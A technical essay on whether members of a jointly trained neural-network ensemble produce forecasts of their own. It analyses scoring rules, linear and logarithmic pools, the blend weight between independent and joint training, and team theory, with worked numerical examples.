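# Whether a member of a jointly trained ensemble has forecasts of its own

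## Ensembles, scoring rules and what "a forecast of its own" could mean

An ensemble is a group of predictors with a rule for combining their outputs into one forecast, called the pool. The predictors, called members, can be people, weather models or neural networks. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-judging competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's weight. They credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with popularizing the idea among forecasters. Simple averages have performed well since then. An equal-weight combination took third place for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, whose results appeared in 2020.

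In this tradition, the members make their forecasts before anyone pools them. Galton's visitors each guessed a weight before the guesses were averaged, and Wang and colleagues review only forecasts from "separate and non-interfering" models, which they take as given. With neural networks, an engineer can instead train all the members at once, score only the pool, and adjust every member in whatever direction improves the pool. Under this joint training, no member has to produce a probability that will be judged on its own. Its output is still a number between 0 and 1 and looks like a forecast. Whether it is one is harder to say, and depends on how pools and scores work.

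### Two ways of pooling

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist who must give the governor a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three equally trusted weather models put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. A linear pool takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 35%. A logarithmic pool takes their geometric mean and rescales it so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the log-odds (logits), log(*p*/(1−*p*)), and converting back to a probability, which here gives about 31%.

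The two pools differ most when one member is nearly certain. With outputs of 0.999 and 0.5, the linear pool gives 0.75 and the logarithmic pool gives about 0.97. In a neural classifier, the last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Averaging the members' outputs after softmax gives a linear pool, and averaging them before softmax gives a logarithmic pool. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) calls these probability averaging and score averaging. Either pool can weight its members unequally, but the examples below need only equal weights.

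### Calibration and proper scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For example, it should rain on four in five of the days with an 80% forecast of rain. Calibration is a property of a long record, not of a single forecast. It is also fairly easy to achieve. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a climatological forecast, such as a smoothed distribution of Seattle's past Independence Day temperatures used to forecast the next one. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction, but it uses no information specific to this year. It often lacks sharpness, meaning concentration on few outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery hold that a forecaster should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

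A scoring rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and a poorly chosen rule rewards people for misstating their beliefs. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Skylar thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and her pay equals the probability she assigned to whatever happens. She expects to earn 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 if she reports her true view, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

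A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats scores as penalties. Under this convention, a rule *S* is proper if a forecaster who believes *q* cannot lower their expected penalty by stating some other *p*, and strictly proper if stating any other *p* raises it. The two best-known rules are both strictly proper, and the proofs for a yes-or-no event are short.

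The quadratic or Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950, charges (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. When the true probability is *q*, the expected charge is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot affect the last term. The first term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by stating the true probabilities.

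The log score charges −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not. The expected charge is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope in *p* is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative below *q* and positive above it. Again the minimum lies at *p* = *q* and nowhere else. The price of misstatement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and states 0.9 gives up 0.04 in expectation under the Brier score and about 0.15 under the log score.

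The same argument applies to models that have no beliefs and no temptation to lie. In Waghmare and Ziegel's version for machine learning, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the only way to minimise its average over the data is to output, for each input, the actual distribution of outcomes given that input. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) likewise applies the argument to fitted models. The target is thus the frequency of the event among cases that give the model the same input, so a model with less information about each case has a different target from a model with more.

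The result holds at the ideal minimum, which requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach it. Actual networks fall short. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) cites the common finding that modern networks are accurate but overconfident, even though the usual training loss is the log score. A proper loss sets the target of training, but only checking the forecasts against outcomes can establish whether a network has reached it.

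### Scoring the members or scoring the pool

An ensemble gives the scoring rule two places to act. With *M* members whose outputs are *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and a linear pool, Jeffares and colleagues distinguish these two objectives:

$$\text{independent: }\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}S(p_j,y)\qquad\qquad\text{joint: }\ S\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j,\;y\Big)$$

The independent loss scores each member's output and then averages the scores, while the joint loss averages the members' outputs and then scores the average. Both use the same strictly proper rule, and both reach their ideal value when the pool is right and all members agree with it. But the guarantee of properness applies to whatever is in the first slot of *S*, which is each member's output in the independent loss and the pool in the joint loss.

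For the Brier score an exact identity connects them, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived in a few lines. Write each member's error as its distance from the pool plus the pool's distance from the outcome, square the sum, and average over members. The cross term vanishes because the members' distances from their own mean sum to zero. What remains, with a bar for the pool, is

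$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j(p_j-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

The pool's squared error equals the mean squared error of the members minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity and others call diversity. Suppose two members output 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens. The pool is their average, 0.7, so its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The members' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each member is 0.2 from the pool, so the spread is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the difference between 0.13 and 0.09.

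Had the event not happened, both error terms would have been much larger, but the spread would still have been 0.04. Krogh and Vedelsby emphasized that the spread can therefore be measured before outcomes are known. The identity also implies that the pool's error is never larger than the average error of its members. The best member can still do better than the pool, and in the example the member at 0.9 has a much lower error.

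Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite the identity as the reason why all ensembles work, when in this form it holds only for squared error with an arithmetic mean. The log score has a counterpart, but with the logarithmic pool. There, as Jeffares and colleagues set out, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from the pool takes the place of the spread. The same two members show what happens when score and pool do not match:

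| Score and pool | Event | Pool's error | Mean member error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, linear (0.70) | happens | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Brier, linear (0.70) | does not happen | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Log, logarithmic (0.75) | happens | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Log, logarithmic (0.75) | does not happen | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| Log, linear (0.70) | happens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Log, linear (0.70) | does not happen | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.29 |

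(Natural logarithms; each entry rounded separately.)

In the matched pairs, the difference depends only on the members. With the log score on a linear pool, a common combination in practice, it also depends on the outcome, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

Neyman and Roughgarden, who proved the general correspondence between scores and pools, interpret the difference in the last column as an agent's profit. A client pays the agent by a proper score. The agent knows nothing about the subject, so it hires experts and pays each of them their share of the same score on their own report. If the agent submits the matching pool, its profit is the same whatever happens, and no other report guarantees as much profit. Each expert's contract rewards a truthful report. Joint training has no equivalent of these contracts, because it scores only the pool.

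By the same identity, minimising the joint loss, which is the pool's error, means minimising the members' mean error while rewarding their spread. Jeffares and colleagues put an adjustable blend weight, λ, on that reward, which gives a family of objectives equal to (1 − λ) times the independent loss plus λ times the joint loss. Training is independent when λ is 0 and joint when λ is 1. Members can increase their spread by learning different things, or merely by shifting their outputs in ways that cancel in the average. Jeffares and colleagues call the second case learner collusion.

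### How members came to pass for forecasters

Krogh and Vedelsby remarked in 1994 that researchers mostly trained the networks of an ensemble individually and combined them afterwards. The modern standard recipe, proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), does the same. It trains several networks, five by default, "independently in parallel". Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the full data with a proper scoring rule as its loss. The recipe averages their probabilities, as a linear pool, only at prediction time. If four of the five networks were removed, the fifth would still be an ordinary probabilistic classifier, trained exactly as it would have been by itself.

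Later designs share most of the weights among members to save computation, but many still score each member's output separately. *TabM* (2024), an ensemble method for tabular data, trains on the mean of its members' individual losses. *TabLoRA* (2026) does the same, then averages the raw scores of its classifiers, which forms a logarithmic pool. A member that is scored separately can still have a poor forecast of its own. In the experiments of *TabM*, the individual members looked overfitted compared with a plain network, and even the best member did no better than a simple network, while the members' average generalised much better.

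Common practice also treats members as forecasters. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe the habit of calibrating each member individually by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This makes sense if each member's output should match frequencies. The loss gives a reason to think so for a separately scored network, but anyone who treats the members of a jointly trained ensemble the same way needs a different reason.

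### Three tests

Calling a member's output "a forecast of its own" could mean several things, and three tests distinguish them. The tests do not address whether a member *believes* anything, which depends on one's theory of belief.

A member passes the incentive test if the training objective rewarded it for outputting its best probability given the information that reached it. An objective that does this for every member is individually proper. The derivations above show that the independent Brier and log losses are individually proper. The test does not measure how well training went, so an overfitted network can pass it even if its probabilities are very inaccurate.

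The calibration test checks whether a member's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The member's history is irrelevant to this test. A member might pass by luck, because somebody corrected it afterwards, or by outputting the base rate every time, as the climatological forecast does.

A member can pass the information test even if its outputs are miscalibrated, as long as a fixed translation can recover probabilities from them. A fixed translation is one rule, chosen once and applied to every case without using the outcome or the other members. For example, a member that outputs 0.9 for events that happen 70% of the time and 0.1 for events that happen 30% of the time is miscalibrated, but a two-entry table that maps 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 fully corrects it. Temperature scaling is a translation of this kind with one adjustable number.

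Taken literally, the information test is too easy to pass, because any member's outputs can be translated into calibrated forecasts by replacing each output with the frequency of events when the member gives that output. If the member always gives the same output, the translation is just the base rate. A more useful test would measure how much of the predictive information in the member's input remains after translation. Suppose a member outputs 0.8 for two equally large groups of events, one in which events happen 90% of the time and one in which they happen 50% of the time, although its input distinguishes the groups. The best fixed translation of 0.8 is then 0.7, which is calibrated over the two groups together but wrong for each.

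## Why a loss on the pool leaves each member's output undetermined

The joint loss depends only on the pool, so it takes the same value for every set of member outputs that gives the same pool. This holds even when every member of the ensemble receives the same input. No member then has information that the others lack, so the correct probability is the same for all of them, and joint training should be most likely to make each member output that probability in this case.

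### Different outputs, same pool

Take two members and an event with a true probability of 0.7. The pool is correct if both members output 0.7. A linear pool is also correct if they output 0.9 and 0.5. A logarithmic pool comes within half a percentage point of 0.7 even with outputs of 0.99 and 0.05, whose log-odds average 0.83, against 0.85 for a probability of 0.7. The expected log losses are:

| Members' outputs | Pool | Pooled loss | First member alone | Second member alone |
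|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | either kind, 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | linear, 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 and 0.05 | logarithmic, 0.70 | 0.611 | 1.389 | 2.112 |

Independent training would favour the first row, which has the lowest average across the last two columns. Under joint training, the three rows are equally good.

The number of equally good alternatives grows quickly with the size of the problem. With *K* possible outcomes, a member's output contains *K* − 1 free numbers, since its probabilities must sum to one, and *M* members have *M*(*K* − 1) between them. Requiring the pool to equal the truth imposes *K* − 1 equations. As long as no outcome has probability zero, the optimal outputs therefore form a set of dimension

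$$M(K-1)-(K-1)=(M-1)(K-1).$$

For two members and a yes-or-no event, the pairs of outputs whose pool is 0.7 form a line. For five members and ten classes, the combinations of outputs that give a particular pool form a set with 36 dimensions. Each input has its own such set, and a flexible enough network can produce outputs at a different point in the set for each input.

A linear pool puts some limits on the members, because no probability can fall below 0 or exceed 1. With two members and a true probability of 0.7, each output must lie between 0.4 and 1. With five members, any one of them can output any probability, since the other four can offset it. The limits tighten near certainty. If two members have a pool of 0.99, neither can output less than 0.98. A logarithmic pool has no such limits, because log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity.

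One member's output can even contain no information about the event. Suppose the first member of a logarithmic pool outputs 0.5 for every input, and the second outputs twice the correct log-odds, which means 0.84 when the truth is 0.7. The pool is then right on every input. The second member is badly overconfident, but halving its log-odds recovers the truth, so it passes the information test. Both members fail the incentive test, as would two jointly trained members that happened to output 0.7 each.

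### Gradients and curvature

Varying the blend weight λ shows what happens between independent and joint training. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2020) studies the blended loss for the log score with a logarithmic pool. For a yes-or-no event, the gradient of this loss can be derived in a few steps.

With *q* again the true probability, the slope of the expected log loss derived earlier becomes simply *p* − *q* when measured in the forecaster's logit *z*, because a small change in *z* moves *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The pool's logit is the mean of the members' logits, and one member moves it at the rate 1/*M*. Weighting the two losses by 1 − λ and λ gives, for member *j*,

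$$\frac{\partial L_\lambda}{\partial z_j}=\frac{1}{M}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,p_j+\lambda\,\bar p-q\Big].$$

At λ = 0 each member's gradient depends on its own output, while at λ = 1 it depends only on the pool and is identical for all members. With linear pools, however, each member's gradient also depends on its own output even under joint training, as the gradient analysis of Jeffares and colleagues shows. For a yes-or-no event the extra factor is *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ), so members near 0.5 move faster than members near 0 or 1. Every member's gradient under joint training still vanishes as soon as the pool is right, whatever the members output.

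Training can come to rest only where every member's gradient is zero. Subtracting the condition for one member from the condition for another leaves

$$(1-\lambda)(p_i-p_j)=0.$$

For any λ other than 1, every member must therefore output *q*. At λ = 1 the equation becomes 0 = 0, and the only remaining requirement is that the pool equals *q*.

Webb and colleagues claim in their appendix that members must agree at every stationary point when λ is not 0. This appears to be a slip, since their gradient formula shows that the condition should be that λ is not 1. Their stated condition excludes λ = 0, where members agree, and includes λ = 1, where they need not. The slip does not affect their results for values of λ between 0 and 1.

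For a yes-or-no event, the loss on a single case has no stationary point, because the recorded outcome is 0 or 1 and no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Averaging the loss over many cases with the same input replaces the outcome with *q*, and this averaged loss has a stationary point.

Curvature measures how strongly the loss pulls outputs back after a small disturbance. Suppose all members start at *q*, and *c* = *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 when *q* is 0.7. If every logit rises by a small amount *t*, every member's probability and the pool's probability rise by about *ct*. Each gradient goes from zero to *ct*/*M*, so the curvature for the common output is *c*/*M*. If instead one logit rises by *t* and another falls by *t*, the pool does not change and the two gradients become plus and minus (1 − λ)*ct*/*M*, so the curvature for differences between members is (1 − λ)*c*/*M*.

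Webb and colleagues obtain the same two values as the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. One eigenvalue belongs to the single direction in which all members move together, and the other to the *M* − 1 directions in which they move apart. The ratio between them is 1/(1 − λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Webb and colleagues suggest that simple gradient methods may perform poorly when λ is close to 1.

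The ratio also determines how long members disagree. In plain gradient descent, a small disturbance decays at a rate proportional to the curvature. The table shows how much of an initial difference between members remains when the pool's error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, assuming the logits can move freely.

| λ | Curvature for the common output | Curvature for differences | Difference remaining |
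|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *c*/*M* | *c*/*M* | 1% |
| 0.5 | *c*/*M* | 0.5 *c*/*M* | 10% |
| 0.9 | *c*/*M* | 0.1 *c*/*M* | 63% |
| 0.99 | *c*/*M* | 0.01 *c*/*M* | 95% |
| 1 | *c*/*M* | 0 | 100% |

An engineer who monitors only the pool's performance and stops training when it looks good would hardly notice the difference between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1.

### Why any λ below 1 has a single honest optimum

With unlimited training, the last two rows differ. The blended loss is the sum of the members' mean loss, with weight 1 − λ, and the pooled loss, with weight λ. If the score is strictly proper, the mean loss reaches its minimum only when every member outputs *q*. The pooled loss reaches its minimum there and at many other points, so the sum is minimized only when every member outputs *q*. This holds for either kind of pool, and for λ = 0.999 as well as λ = 0.5.

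For the Brier score with a linear pool, the size of the incentive is easy to see. The members' mean error equals the pool's error plus the spread, so the blended loss is

$$L_\lambda=(\text{pool's error})+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{spread}).$$

The loss penalizes disagreement between members by (1 − λ) times the spread of their outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 have a spread of 0.04, so the penalty is 0.02 at λ = 0.5, 0.0004 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1.

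The argument assumes that every member can output *q* on every input, which small networks often cannot do. Suppose the first of two members outputs 0.9 on some group of inputs where the truth is 0.7, because it has too few parameters to fit every group. Setting the slope of the blended Brier loss with respect to the second member's output to zero gives that member's best output, 0.7 − 0.2λ/(2 − λ).

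| λ | Second member's best output | Resulting pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The second member's best output depends on the first member's error unless λ = 0. For every λ above 0, outputting its own best estimate minimizes a member's expected loss only if the other members are right on average. A blended objective is therefore individually proper in a weaker sense than independent training. In this example, the pool improves as the second member's output moves further from its own best estimate.

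Jeffares and colleagues give another way to see this compensation. They show that, for squared error, the blended loss equals, up to a constant factor, an independent loss in which each member's target is *y* − α(pool output − *y*) instead of the outcome *y*, with λ = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². At λ = 0.75, α is 1, so if the pool's output is 0.7, each member's target is 1.3 when the event happens and −0.7 when it doesn't. At λ = 0.99, α is 9 and the targets are 3.7 and −6.3. If the true probability is 0.7, the target averages 0.7 at both values of λ. But if limited capacity leaves the pool 0.01 too high, the average target at λ = 0.99 is 0.09 below the true probability.

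Keeping λ below 1 can also improve the pool itself when data are limited and noisy. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, describe diversity as a form of inverse regularisation, where regularisation means restraining a model so that it does not fit noise. The connection is simplest for members whose outputs are linear in their weights. Their spread is then a quadratic function of the weights, so the penalty on spread acts much like weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, and raising λ weakens it. Reeve and Brown prove that, for members of limited capacity, λ = 1 is never the best choice when the outcomes are noisy. The λ that makes the ensemble most accurate may still leave its members far from honest.

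### Negative correlation learning and the limit on λ

Researchers were adjusting this trade-off in regression well before Webb and colleagues formulated it for probabilities. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, trace the method to Rosen, who in 1996 trained networks one after another with a penalty on errors that correlated with those of earlier networks. Liu and Yao then trained all the networks together and called the method negative correlation learning. The abstract of their *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) states that the aim is "specialization and cooperation" rather than unbiased individual networks with uncorrelated errors, so they accepted that a member could be wrong by itself.

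In the version that Brown and colleagues analyse, the penalty for member *i* is λ times its difference from the pool, multiplied by the sum of the other members' differences from the pool. All the differences sum to zero, so the others' sum is minus member *i*'s difference. The penalty is therefore −λ times the square of member *i*'s difference, which rewards the member for being far from the pool.

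Liu's derivation of the gradient treated the pool as constant while one member's output changed. Brown and colleagues call this "clearly an incorrect assumption", since the pool moves by 1/*M* of the change. Without the assumption, the reward term gains a factor of 2(1 − 1/*M*), which is 1.6 for five members. The factor is the same throughout training, so the mistake only rescales λ. The original authors told Brown and colleagues that they had made the assumption partly to save computation, and partly because it gave a neat result at λ = 1, where each member's gradient becomes the pool's output minus the target. With outputs *f* and target *t*, the gradient they used is

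$$(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)=(1-\lambda)f_i+\lambda\bar f-t,$$

which has the same form as the gradient for probabilities above. Negative correlation learning is thus the blended objective for squared error, and at λ = 1 it trains the whole ensemble as one large model.

Brown and colleagues also give a reason to set λ above 0. Over repeated training sets, the pool's expected squared error is the square of the members' average bias, plus 1/*M* times their average variance, plus (1 − 1/*M*) times their average covariance. Training members separately does not control the covariance, and rewarding spread can lower it. But their algebra also shows that the members' mean error and their spread share a component, which cancels when the spread is subtracted from the mean error to get the pool's error. Part of this component is the average squared distance between each member's expected output and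 the pool's expected output. For example, two members with permanent offsets of +0.2 and −0.2 add 0.04 to both their mean error and their spread, leaving the pool's error unchanged. A reward for spread gives these offsets the same weight as any other disagreement.

When λ is above 1, the penalty on spread becomes negative, so members can lower the blended loss by moving apart. For example, in a two-member logarithmic pool with a true probability of 0.7 and λ = 1.1, the logits can move a distance *t* to either side of the correct value. The pooled loss stays at 0.611, while the members' mean loss grows by about half of *t*. The blended loss falls from 0.19 at *t* = 10 to −4.3 at *t* = 100 and has no minimum.

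Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens for every λ above 1 whenever the members' loss has no upper limit, and their proof covers linear pools as well. One member's probability for an outcome that can happen approaches zero, so its log loss grows without limit, while the other members keep the pool away from zero. The theorem does not apply to the Brier score, which never exceeds 1 for a probability, but λ above 1 is no safer with that score. With λ = 1.1, two members and a truth of 0.7, the best outputs are 1 and 0.33, which pool to 0.67, so even the combined forecast is wrong.

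Earlier work on regression set a higher limit on λ, *M*/(*M* − 1), which is 1.25 for five members. That limit applies when one member moves and the others stay fixed, because the curvature of the blended loss is then (*c*/*M*)(1 − λ(1 − 1/*M*)), which remains positive until λ reaches *M*/(*M* − 1). If two members move in opposite directions, the curvature is (1 − λ)*c*/*M*, which turns negative as soon as λ passes 1. A check that moves one member at a time would therefore miss the problem when λ is between 1 and *M*/(*M* − 1).

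### What settles the outputs at λ = 1

The loss does not determine each member's output, so the output that joint training produces depends partly on where the member started. With a logarithmic pool and freely adjustable logits, every member receives the same gradient, so each step of gradient descent moves all the logits by the same amount and preserves the gaps between them. If two members both start at 0.5 and the true probability is 0.7, both finish at 0.7. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, the pool still starts at 0.5 and finishes at 0.7, but the members finish at 0.95 and 0.21.

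A constant gap across inputs would barely affect the information test, because subtracting a constant from the member's logit would recover the truth. But the starting weights are random, so there is no reason to expect one. On another input with a truth of 0.7, the starting values might be reversed, and the first member would finish at 0.21. On a third input, where both members start at 0.5 and the truth is 0.95, the first member would finish at 0.95 and be right. No fixed translation can turn its output of 0.95 into 0.7 on the first input and 0.95 on the third.

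A real network cannot adjust each logit independently, because training on one input changes its outputs on others. The same gradient reaches every member's output, but it then passes through that member's own weights, so the members' outputs change by different amounts. The gaps between them can therefore grow or shrink, and at λ = 1 the loss does not correct them.

Weight decay can select among the optimal outputs, because the penalty is lowest for those that need the smallest weights. For two identical members with one adjustable weight each, the penalty for a given average logit is smallest when they share it equally. Both members then output 0.7, as they would if each gave an honest forecast, but this result depends on the members being alike. Suppose a given change in weight moves the first member's logit twice as far as the second's. The penalty is then smallest when the first member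 supplies four fifths of the total logit, and the outputs are 0.80 and 0.58. Both members received the same input, and the gap between their outputs reflects only the scale of their internal features. Weight decay also pulls the pool slightly towards 0.5, so engineers usually keep it weak, and a weak penalty may not remove the initial gaps between members before training stops.

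## What members with different information learn to report

The previous section assumed that every member receives the same input, but in many ensembles the inputs differ. One model in a hospital may receive laboratory results while another receives X-rays, or an engineer may give each network a different subset of the columns in a table. Each member then has a private signal, meaning information that the others lack. When members share an input, the pooled loss leaves their individual outputs free to vary. Private signals remove most of that freedom, but the output they determine for each member is usually not that member's own probability.

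### The best report to an average

Suppose *M* members report *r*₁ to *r*ₘ to an equally weighted linear pool, and the training loss is the pool's squared error. Let *b*ᵢ be the probability of the event given member *i*'s signal *s*ᵢ, which is the output that independent training is meant to produce. Below, "belief" means only this conditional probability.

For each signal, joint training moves *r*ᵢ to reduce the pool's average error over all the cases in which member *i* has that signal. The slope of this average is zero when the pool matches the outcome on average across those cases:

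$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(r_i+\sum_{j\neq i}E[r_j\mid s_i]\Big)=b_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_i=M\,b_i-\sum_{j\neq i}E[r_j\mid s_i].$$

A member's best report is *M* times its belief, minus the expected sum of the other members' reports given its signal. A human forecaster might estimate that sum by thinking about colleagues. A network needs no model of the other members, because gradient descent adjusts its output until the pooled forecast is right on average for that signal.

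If *a*ᵢ is the average report expected from the others, the same formula becomes

$$r_i=b_i+(M-1)(b_i-a_i).$$

The member outputs its belief plus a correction, which is its belief minus the others' expected average, multiplied by *M* − 1, the number of other members. If its belief is 0.6 and there is one other member whose reports average 0.5 in such cases, the best report is 0.7. If the other member's reports average 0.3, it is 0.9. With four others averaging 0.5, it is 1.0. With nine, the formula gives 1.5, which is not a probability. Squared error rises steadily on either side of its minimum, so the best allowed report is then 1, and in general the formula's result has to be clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

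### Two noisy measurements

A numerical forecast shows the effect without clipping. Let the unknown quantity *X* have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of two members sees *X* plus its own independent noise, also with variance 1. Half of the variance in what a member sees is noise, so the honest report for a member that sees *s* is *s*/2.

Now suppose both members report *as* for some number *a*. When the first member sees *s*₁, the second member's signal averages *s*₁/2, and its report averages *as*₁/2. The best-response formula gives

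$$a\,s_1=2\cdot\frac{s_1}{2}-\frac{a\,s_1}{2},$$

so *a* = 2/3. The pool is then (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/3, which is the best possible forecast from both signals together, and no other pair of reports can improve on it.

With honest reports, the pool is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/4. Its error consists of half of *X*, which contributes 1/4, and a quarter of each noise term, which together contribute 1/8, for a total of 0.375. Joint training lowers this to 0.333. But each member's own error rises from 0.500 to 0.556, because reporting 2*s*/3 passes on more of the noise. The same calculation for *M* members gives a report of *Ms*/(*M* + 1):

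| Members | Report after joint training | Pool's error, honest | Pool's error, joint | Member's error, honest | Member's error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67*s* | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.83*s* | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.91*s* | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.835 |
| 50 | 0.98*s* | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.962 |

A member that ignored its signal and always reported 0 would have an error of 1. Each member of the ensemble of 50 does barely better alone, although its signal is as good as before. It has almost stopped correcting for noise, because averaging 50 reports removes most of the noise. Its output still passes the information test, because multiplying it by 0.51 recovers the honest forecast. With two members, the factor is 3/4. The member fails the incentive test. It also fails the calibration test, because its reports are too extreme.

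Corrections become much larger when the other members cannot adjust. Suppose an engineer freezes nine honest members and trains a tenth on the pool's error. The formula gives the tenth member a report of 2.75*s*, which compensates for the cautious reports of the other nine. The pool's error falls from 0.275 to 0.174, but the tenth member's own error is 10.6, more than twenty times that of an honest member.

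### Clipping and yes-or-no events

Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and each member receives a signal that matches the outcome 70% of the time, with errors that are independent across members. A member that receives "yes" has a belief of 0.70 that the event will happen, and one that receives "no" has a belief of 0.30.

| Members | Report on "yes" after joint training | Pool's error, honest | Pool's error, joint | Member's error, honest | Member's error, joint |
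|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.210 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.300 |

With two members, a report of 0.84 is also the correct probability when both signals are "yes", so the pool is right in every case. With four or more members, the formula gives reports above 1, so each member always reports 0 or 1. Each report is then a vote, and the pool is the share of "yes" votes. Under a log score, such a member would have an infinite loss the first time it was wrong, but the pooled Brier loss does not discourage voting.

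A two-entry table can still turn these votes back into 0.70 and 0.30, but this stops working once signals vary in strength. Suppose half of the signals are right 70% of the time and half are right 80% of the time, and each of five members is told which kind it has. After a "yes" signal, the best report is 1 for both kinds. The best a fixed table can do is translate that 1 to 0.75, so clipping loses the information about signal strength that an honest report would have contained.

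### How much freedom remains

The best pool is unique, so any two optimal sets of reports can differ only by offsets that cancel. With a shared input, the offsets can be any functions of that input that sum to zero. With two separate signals, they must satisfy *h*₁(*s*₁) + *h*₂(*s*₂) = 0 for every pair of signals that can occur. If every pair can occur, each offset must be constant, because changing *s*₁ while *s*₂ stays fixed leaves *h*₂(*s*₂) unchanged, so *h*₁(*s*₁) cannot change either. For example, one member may report 2*s*₁/3 + 0.1 and the other 2*s*₂/3 − 0.1.

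Most real ensembles fall between these two cases. If two medical models both receive the patient's age, and each also receives test results that the other does not, their offsets can be any functions of age that cancel each other out, but the offsets cannot depend on the test results.

For members with the same input, any blend weight λ below 1 has a single honest optimum. With private signals, only λ = 0 does. In the example with two noisy measurements, the blended loss leads each member to report *s*/(2 − λ/2):

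| λ | Best report | Free offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500*s* | none |
| 0.5 | 0.571*s* | none |
| 0.9 | 0.645*s* | none |
| 0.99 | 0.664*s* | none |
| 1 | 0.667*s* | any constant |

Setting λ slightly below 1 therefore removes the arbitrary part of the outputs and leaves almost all of the correction in place.

### Teams with one goal and different information

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a team as decision makers who have different information and a common goal. Jointly trained members are a team in this sense, since each has its own signal and all are trained only to reduce the pooled loss. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s on, and their discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* (1955) became a journal article in 1962.

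*Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) restates Radner's condition for an optimal team with quadratic costs. The condition relates a member's own decision, the decisions it expects from the others given its information, and its estimate of the unknown quantity. Applying this condition to the pool's squared error gives the best-response formula above. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) proves Radner's result that, with normally distributed signals, the best decision is linear in the signal. This is why the example could assume reports of the form *as*.

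Team theory also shows whether members that adjust to one another can get stuck. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, call a set of rules person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the expected cost by changing its own rule alone, and team-optimal if no joint change can lower it. For example, two people who always meet at the less convenient entrance of a station would miss each other if only one switched, but would do better if both did. Under mild conditions, Radner's theorem rules out such cases when the cost is convex in the decisions, as the pool's squared error is in the reports.

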